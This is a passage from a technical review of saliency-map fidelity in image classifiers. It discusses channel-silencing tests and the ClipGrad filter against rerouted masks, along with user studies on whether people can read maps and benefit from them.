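$$-f_c\bigl(\alpha_q \odot x + (1-\alpha_q)\odot r\bigr) + \beta\,\Bigl|\sum_i \alpha_{q,i} - (1-q)d\Bigr|$$

Here $f_c$ is the class score before softmax, $r$ is the replacement colour and $d$ is the number of pixels. The second term, weighted by $\beta$, penalises masks that keep too much or too little. A mask value between 0 and 1 blends the original pixel with the replacement.

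On 3,000 ImageNet photographs, these unconstrained masks had an insertion score of 0.729 on VGG16, against 0.487 for the best existing method, and 0.849 on ResNet50, against 0.566. They also had the worst deletion scores, 0.185 and 0.207. A poor deletion score alone would not prove that the classifier used a different internal computation, since a region can be sufficient for a classification without being necessary.

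A second test, adapted from Wagner and colleagues, replaced the photograph with an entirely black image. The program optimised a mask for each of the 999 ImageNet classes that the network did not already predict for that image. The masks made the network predict the intended class in 92.8% to 100% of cases across five convolutional networks, and in 99.5% of cases for DeiT-Small, a vision transformer.

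A black image contains no evidence for any of these classes, so the evidence must come from the masking. The replacement value was the average colour, which is roughly grey, so a partly transparent mask can produce patterns in any shade between black and grey. The test proves that the search can create evidence that the image doesn't contain, but not that it did so on real photographs, where the insertion test also shows or hides whole pixels without blending them.

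### Silencing the channels behind the original answer

Zhang and McMillan therefore also test real photographs by switching off parts of the network. A convolutional network's late layers contain hundreds or thousands of channels, each of which detects a particular feature across the image. The test has three steps:

1. Run the classifier on the intact photograph and set one channel in the last feature block to zero, choosing the channel whose loss lowers confidence most.
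2. Repeat until confidence has fallen to half its original value or less.
3. Run the insertion test twice, once with the full network and once with these channels at zero.

The ratio of the two insertion scores is

$$\rho = \frac{\text{insertion score with the channels silenced}}{\text{insertion score with the full network}}$$

The higher $\rho$ is, the more of the map's score remains without the channels that supported the original answer. The invented figures below illustrate this for two maps of one photograph.

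| Share restored | Map A, full network | Map A, silenced | Map B, full network | Map B, silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 30% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 70% | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.86 | 0.69 |

Map B has the higher insertion score, but its $\rho$ is 0.80, compared with 0.40 for map A. The pixels inserted using map B must be activating other channels that are enough to produce the answer.

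In the real experiment, the unconstrained masks had a $\rho$ of 0.793 on VGG16 and 0.822 on ResNet50, while the other methods in the main comparison ranged from 0.36 to 0.46. Silencing the same number of randomly chosen channels on VGG16 left nearly the whole score intact for every method ($\rho$ of about 0.995), so the number of lost channels does not explain the drop. If the averages are taken at face value, the unconstrained masks keep an insertion score of about 0.58 on VGG16 with the channels silenced, which is higher than any other method scored with the full network.

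This difference can be almost invisible in insertion scores. On 500 bird photographs with VGG16, the unconstrained masks scored 0.783 and Grad-CAM scored 0.743, but their $\rho$ values were 0.736 and 0.482, respectively.

Silencing the channels in the second step at least halves confidence on the intact photograph, so a map that works in the same way should lose about half its score or more. When Zhang and McMillan changed the target from 50% of the original confidence to 25% or 75%, the other methods' $\rho$ values on VGG16 changed with it, to 0.21–0.28 and 0.49–0.57 respectively. The values for the unconstrained masks were much higher, at 0.73 and 0.85.

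The original channels can still contribute to the class score when $\rho$ is high. Suppose they add 4 to the score in the intact photograph, other channels add nothing, and the only competing class has a score of 0. Silencing the original channels lowers confidence from 0.98 to 0.50. If a masked image gets 4 from the original channels and another 4 from different ones, silencing the original channels still leaves a confidence of 0.98. $\rho$ is then close to 1, although the original channels supply half the score. This could happen in the experiment because the search maximises the raw score while $\rho$ uses confidence, and confidence near 1 hardly changes as the score rises.

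The activations are partly consistent with a different internal computation. In the last block of ResNet50, the mean squared error between the masked images' activations and the original image's was 1.49 for the unconstrained masks and 0.82 or less for every other method. But the cosine similarity for the unconstrained masks, which compares the pattern of activations regardless of overall strength, was 0.59, higher than for plain gradients or integrated gradients. Much of the difference may therefore be in how strongly the channels respond. Even so, the masked images, unlike the intact photograph, supplied enough evidence through other channels to keep confidence high.

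### A filter that limits rerouting

Zhang and McMillan then restrict the search with a filter called ClipGrad. At each step, the program compares every internal activation with its value for the intact photograph. If the next update would push an activation further from that value, ClipGrad sets the corresponding gradient to zero. With $h$ as the original activation, $\tilde h$ as the current one and $\gamma$ as the gradient of the quantity to be minimised, the strict version blocks the update when

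$$(\gamma \le 0 \text{ and } \tilde h > h) \quad\text{or}\quad (\gamma > 0 \text{ and } \tilde h \le h)$$

A negative gradient would raise the activation and a positive one would lower it. A looser version stops the search only from raising activations that were zero or negative for the intact photograph. Both versions change the search for the mask and leave the classifier unchanged.

| Method | VGG16 insertion | VGG16 deletion | VGG16 ρ | ResNet50 insertion | ResNet50 deletion | ResNet50 ρ |
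|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained masks | 0.729 | 0.185 | 0.793 | 0.849 | 0.207 | 0.822 |
| Loose filter | 0.566 | 0.081 | 0.423 | 0.626 | 0.093 | 0.458 |
| Strict filter | 0.512 | 0.117 | 0.360 | 0.590 | 0.121 | 0.422 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.102 | 0.388 | 0.563 | 0.139 | 0.433 |
| RISE | 0.431 | 0.103 | 0.357 | 0.480 | 0.125 | 0.382 |

Both filters bring $\rho$ back to the level of existing methods, improve deletion, and cut the success rate on black images to 0.4% or less on every network tested. But they also take away a large part of the insertion score. Without a filter, the masks beat the best existing method on insertion by 0.24 on VGG16 and 0.28 on ResNet50. That lead falls to 0.08 and 0.06 with the loose filter, and to about 0.02 on both networks with the strict one.

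Rerouting may not account for all of the lost score. The filter may also block legitimate ways of showing that a small region is enough, because any partial photograph activates the network somewhat differently from the whole. But the results give little reason to think the original lead reflected greater fidelity.

A third version of the filter, which only prevents activations from falling below their original values, shows why checking $\rho$ alone is not enough. On VGG16 its $\rho$ was 0.424, about the same as the loose filter's, yet it still produced the requested class from a black image 95.2% of the time.

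### Whether a different route makes a map wrong

A saliency map ranks pixels, not channels, so whether it needs internal fidelity depends on the claim it is used to support. A rerouted map can be correct if the claim is only that certain pixels are enough to produce an answer when shown alone. But output control is not enough to show that the classifier used those pixels in the intact photograph. People usually want a saliency map to support this second claim, which is closer to the general definition of fidelity as agreement with how the classifier works.

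Carter and colleagues found that small subsets of an image can be sufficient for a network's answer. Silencing the channels behind the original answer could also give some evidence of whether the network relies on those subsets when it is given the whole image.

But every step of an insertion test changes the network's activations, and Zhang and McMillan do not identify a value of $\rho$ at which the change makes a map unfaithful. They present their measures as a way to rank methods, not to certify them. The result also depends on choosing channels one at a time in a single block. Setting a channel to zero can itself create an unnatural state inside the network, much as a black patch does in an image. Replacing channels with their average values was no better, because it sometimes gave ratios above 1.

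On the vision transformer, the evidence from $\rho$ is weak. Zhang and McMillan hide the image patches that supported the original answer there, instead of silencing channels. The unconstrained masks had a ratio of 0.453, which the strict filter lowered to 0.397, but two established methods, AttnLRP and SLOC, had slightly higher ratios of 0.467 and 0.462. Hiding patches is also closer to an ordinary removal test than to a test of internal computation. The evidence for rerouting on this network therefore comes mainly from the black images and changes in the activations.

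The choice of replacement value may matter too. The unconstrained masks scored higher on insertion than the strictly filtered ones whether the replacement was the average colour or a blur, but Zhang and McMillan did not test ROAD's interpolation or changes that keep the image close to the training data. Either might make it harder for a search to create artificial evidence. The masks' top-ranked pixels were scattered in small fragments, and interpolation would soften the edges around them.

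No one has run these internal checks on Ra-NEM or AHA, so rerouting could account for part of their high scores. They probably cause less of it, because both train one network on thousands of photographs, which makes it harder to tailor a pattern to each image, and both optimise deletion as well as insertion or an equivalent. AHA also ranks whole squares during training. However, its extra optimisation steps on single photographs bring it closer to the search that Zhang and McMillan studied, so the maps produced by those steps would be the first to test.

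## Whether people can judge fidelity and benefit from it

Removing pixels or turning off channels to test a map's fidelity requires running the classifier, but most people who use a saliency map only look at it, as a doctor might with a map of a scan. Researchers have tested whether these people can tell from a map what the classifier used, and whether maps with higher fidelity scores help them more.

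### Reading a classifier's evidence from a map

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, trained networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in photographs with a word written at the bottom. For one network the word always named the object, and for another it was random. They then tested each network on photographs without the word and concluded that it used the image if its accuracy stayed high.

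They then showed saliency maps of these two networks to 50 people recruited online. Each person judged one network in six tasks, which covered the three classes and two saliency methods, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. In each task, the person looked at four photographs with their maps and rated how important the image and the caption were to the network. People correctly identified which was more important 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were very confident roughly as often when wrong as when right.

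With 300 answers, the margin of error is about six percentage points, so people may have had a slight ability to read the maps. The answer key is also uncertain for the network whose captions always named the object. Its high accuracy without captions shows that the image alone was enough, but the network may still have used both image and caption, like the bicycle classifier that needs only one of two wheels. The key is more certain for the network with random captions, because those captions carried no information about the class. Yet people who looked at that network's maps of cabs saw no clear difference in importance between image and caption.

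Kim and colleagues found that whenever one saliency method conveyed the right answer, the other did not. This suggests that the maps gave conflicting impressions and that people were not just guessing. Someone who saw only one of the two maps could not have known whether it conveyed the right answer. The result does not show whether the maps were unfaithful or people misread them.

### Where people look

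A viewer may judge a map by whether it marks what they would have looked at themselves. In *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how faithful a map would be if it marked exactly where people looked. They used eye-tracking data from two tasks with 144 ImageNet photographs. In one task, people named the object as quickly as possible. In the other, they typed an explanation of why the photograph showed that object, as if for a young child.

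Liu and colleagues turned the eye movements into human attention maps and scored the maps' fidelity by insertion and deletion on two classifiers, ResNet-50 and Xception. The human attention maps had lower fidelity than maps from Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++. A viewer who used their own gaze as the standard would therefore have underrated the more faithful maps.

Attention maps from the explaining task scored better than those from the naming task. Liu and colleagues suggest that people look at just enough to name an object, but take in as much relevant detail as they can when they have to explain. Explaining also takes longer, so people's eyes probably cover more of the photograph. Insertion tends to favour more spread-out maps, which may account for part of the difference.

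The pattern largely reversed for object detectors, networks that also locate each object. Liu and colleagues recorded the eye movements of people searching for vehicles in driving scenes, with 49 people viewing one set of images and 27 viewing another. In most cases, attention maps made from these eye movements had better insertion scores than gradient-based maps of the detectors, although the participants knew nothing about how the detectors worked.

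Liu and colleagues conclude that people and detectors may use similar features, which existing saliency methods capture badly. When they adjusted a gradient-based method to make its maps resemble human attention, its insertion score on one detector rose from 0.010 to 0.084. But smoothing the maps alone raised the score to 0.081, and on the other detector it did slightly better than all the adjustments together. Human attention maps may therefore owe much of their advantage over gradient maps to smoothness, rather than to showing what the detectors use.

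### Finding a fault that nobody has mentioned

Kim and colleagues told participants to compare the image and the caption, but a developer looking for an unknown fault doesn't know in advance what to compare. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model.

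In one study, researchers built flawed classifiers of dog breeds by adding an artefact, such as a text tag, to every training photograph of one breed. A classifier counted as flawed if adding the artefact to other photographs made it choose that breed more than 85% of the time. The researchers warned one of two groups of participants about possible artefacts. All participants rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

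The median rating of a flawed classifier was 4 in both groups without explanations and 3, the middle of the scale, with SmoothGrad maps. The maps made people more hesitant, but neither group rejected the classifier. Participants rejected it, with a median rating of 2, only when they had received the warning and saw a different kind of explanation, which measures a network's sensitivity to a named concept such as "tag".

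Separate tests without participants help to explain why. Adebayo and colleagues added a hospital tag to hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty and trained a network to estimate bone age. On X-rays with the tag, four gradient-based methods marked it fairly well. But they also tended to mark it for another network that had no fault and ignored the tag, so a reader of the maps could easily suspect that network wrongly. The similarity between its maps and a map of the tag alone ranged from 0.46 to 0.61, where 1 means identical.

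A saliency map cannot mark a tag on an X-ray that has none. The flawed and sound networks' maps of untagged X-rays still differed, with similarities of only 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods. However, someone checking a single network has no sound version to compare it with, and the difference need not point to a tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown faults.

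### Learning to predict a classifier

Another way to test whether people understand a classifier is to ask them to predict its answers. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, did this with 1,150 people recruited online. Each person studied five photographs with the classifier's answers, predicted its answers for seven new photographs, and repeated this twice with fresh photographs. Most people saw saliency maps while studying but not during the test, because a map could give away the answer. Colin and colleagues measured usefulness as

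$$U = \frac{\text{accuracy after studying with maps}}{\text{accuracy after studying without maps}}$$

averaged over the three rounds. A value of 1 means that the maps made no difference.

The experiment had three tasks. In the first, a classifier distinguished wolves from huskies mainly by the background. In the second, a classifier sorted leaves that look alike to most people into two plant families. The third used red foxes and kit foxes from ImageNet, which the classifier often confused. The table shows the usefulness scores, with statistically significant improvements in bold. The control map marks areas where people tend to look and does not use the classifier.

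| Map | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Maps can clearly help people predict a classifier's answers. In the last round of the wolf and husky task, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted 84.1% of the answers correctly, compared with 62.9% for people who had seen no maps. But no method helped with the fox images. Colin and colleagues also conclude from the control map that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but the evidence is thin because the differences are small and the control map did slightly better than no map on the leaf images.

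They then compared usefulness with fidelity, measured by the deletion score. Methods with better deletion scores were not more useful, and if anything were slightly less so. The insertion and μFidelity scores did not predict usefulness any better.

This finding uses deletion and insertion scores to measure fidelity, and earlier sections gave reasons to doubt that these scores rank methods correctly. The comparison also covers only six methods per task, so a correlation within one task would have to reach about 0.81 to be statistically significant. The methods' maps also differ in sharpness and noise, and either could affect how well people learn from them. A cleaner experiment would make all the maps with one method, but show some participants maps of the right network and others maps of a different network. The two sets would look similar but differ in fidelity.

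How useful a map is depends on the task. Plain gradients were among the least useful maps for wolves and huskies but tied for the most useful on leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that gradients break up a large region, such as a snowy background, into scattered dots, but suit fine details such as the veins of a leaf. Grad-CAM's coarse maps suit large regions better than fine details.

Colin and colleagues propose that maps did not help with the foxes because people need to know what the classifier detects as well as where. A map may mark the ears without showing whether their shape or their colour matters. In support, they found that maps were less useful when the marked regions of the two classes looked more alike, and they suggest that maps stop helping above some level of similarity. Their figures do not fit a strict limit, because the similarity score for integrated gradients was higher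 on the leaves (0.411), where the maps helped, than on the foxes (0.388), where they did not.

An earlier experiment found a smaller benefit. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a network would recognise a cat or horse in 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants could study 12 similar ones with the network's results, and half the participants also saw maps from relevance propagation. Participants with maps were right 60.7% of the time and those without 55.1%, a difference of less than one photograph in 14. The maps did not affect participants' confidence.

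Across both groups, people predicted 79.4% of the network's correct answers, but only 46.9% of the cases where it reported an animal that wasn't there and 36.7% of those where it missed an animal. They expected the network to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in only 42.9%. Someone who expected an error every time would have scored 57.1%, slightly better than the group without maps.

The maps did change what people noticed. Participants listed features they thought the network used. With maps, 83.9% of these features were parts a map can mark, such as ears and legs, compared with 54.6% without maps. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that the maps may draw attention away from contrast and lighting, which can affect the network but have no location in the image.

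### Spotting errors and doubting correct answers

In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) studied errors in more detail with 631 people. Participants saw a photograph and predicted which of two classes a ResNet-50 had chosen. The saliency maps in the study came from a procedure mathematically equivalent to RISE. In some conditions, participants also saw example photographs of each class. The paper uses "fidelity" to mean agreement between a person's prediction and the classifier's answer, which is unrelated to the fidelity of a map.

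The table compares 76 people who had no explanation with 66 who had both maps and helpful examples.

| Classifier's answer | Predicted correctly, no explanation | Predicted correctly, maps and examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| All trials | 49.8% | 55.0% |

Without help, people mostly assumed that the classifier would give the answer they would have given. The explanations made them better at anticipating errors but worse at anticipating correct answers. The overall gain depends on the experiment's unusual mix, in which the classifier was wrong in two thirds of the trials. If $e$ is the share of wrong answers, the overall change in percentage points is

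$$11.4\,e - 6.4\,(1-e)$$

This is positive only when $e$ is above about 0.36. If the classifier were right three quarters of the time and people reacted in the same way, the same explanations would lower their accuracy from about 72% to 70%.

Yang and colleagues also estimated the effect of maps separately from that of examples. Maps multiplied the odds that a person would predict the true class by 0.57 when the classifier was right and by 0.65 when it was wrong. Maps therefore made people more doubtful by a similar amount in both cases, as general suspicion would. Yang and colleagues suggest that the maps exposed unsuitable features that the classifier used, but these figures don't show that maps helped people tell its errors from its correct answers. By contrast, helpful examples improved predictions more than randomly chosen ones when the classifier was right, but had no clear effect when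 it was wrong.

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested how well 320 people could judge whether a classifier's answer was right. All participants saw the photograph and the answer and confidence of a ResNet-34. Some also saw a saliency map or the three most similar training photographs from the predicted class. A control group saw maps from a program that marks the most prominent object without using the classifier. The table shows how often people judged correctly on a mixture of ordinary photographs and ones altered to make the network misclassify them.

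| Added information | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Prominent-object control | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Extremal perturbation searches for the region that gives the highest confidence when the rest of the image is hidden, so it resembles the methods that optimise insertion. It did not differ significantly from the control on ImageNet, and on dog breeds it was significantly worse than no explanation. When Nguyen and colleagues reweighted the results to match the usual mix of ImageNet photographs, without the altered ones, all three kinds of map, including the control, improved accuracy by roughly two to four percentage points. A map can therefore help people judge answers without containing any information about the classifier, perhaps just by drawing attention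 to the object.

Eleven machine-learning researchers also did the ImageNet task. The five who used Grad-CAM were right 68.0% of the time, compared with 76.7% for the six who saw similar photographs. These groups are too small for firm conclusions, but the results don't suggest that experts benefit more from Grad-CAM.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether a map's overlap with human-drawn boxes predicted how well people did with the map. The correlations were weak, ranging from −0.12 to 0.22. Overlap measures plausibility rather than fidelity, and these results show that plausibility scores can't replace a user study either.

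### Asking people for ratings

Some user studies ask for opinions instead of testing performance. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision saw gradient maps of three differently trained networks. They rated how much they agreed that a map gave enough information to understand the decision, and that it made them trust the classification. Such ratings can show which maps people prefer, but not whether people understood the network. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study, for example, were often very confident about wrong readings.

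A recognition test avoids this reliance on opinion. In one of the experiments in *ConEx* (2026), 58 participants saw an image with a highlighted concept and had to find the matching concept among five candidates. A correct match shows that a person can recognise the concept, which is necessary for using the explanation, but it does not show whether the network used that concept.

### Whether an explanation has to be useful

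These results are compatible with two views of how much fidelity matters. On one view, an explanation must be faithful whether or not fidelity helps users, because an explanation that misrepresents the classifier is false. The prominent-object maps support this view. If usefulness were the only standard, they would explain the ResNet-34 as well as Grad-CAM's maps do, even though the program that made them never used that network. They might help someone check a label, but they could not show that a network relied on a hospital tag.

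On the other view, a faithful map that nobody can use has failed as an explanation. Colin and colleagues point out that a complete list of a network's parameters would be entirely faithful and let someone calculate every answer, but no person could understand it. They treat an explanation's usefulness as a combination of its fidelity and how easily people can understand it.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a paper on language models, brings the two views closer. It counts an explanation as faithful if seeing it helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. The result therefore depends on the observer. If a map helps a computer program predict the classifier but does not help people, it contains useful information in a form that people cannot read. If it helps neither, displaying the map more clearly will not help.

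Sometimes a saliency map doesn't help people because one number per patch can't convey enough about the classifier. The two bicycle classifiers in the section on interacting pixels have the same map, so no person or program could use it to predict how their answers differ. In a user study, this would count as a failure to help, even if the map divided the credit as fairly as the format allows.

People may also want to know something that the map was not made to explain. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) argues that researchers should first ask what a user wants to know, and warns that users may otherwise misread the map. For a photograph of a sports car, a user may want to know what supports that label, or why the classifier chose it over another kind of car. The windscreen could support the label without explaining that choice, so a map that is faithful for one question could mislead someone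 asking the other.
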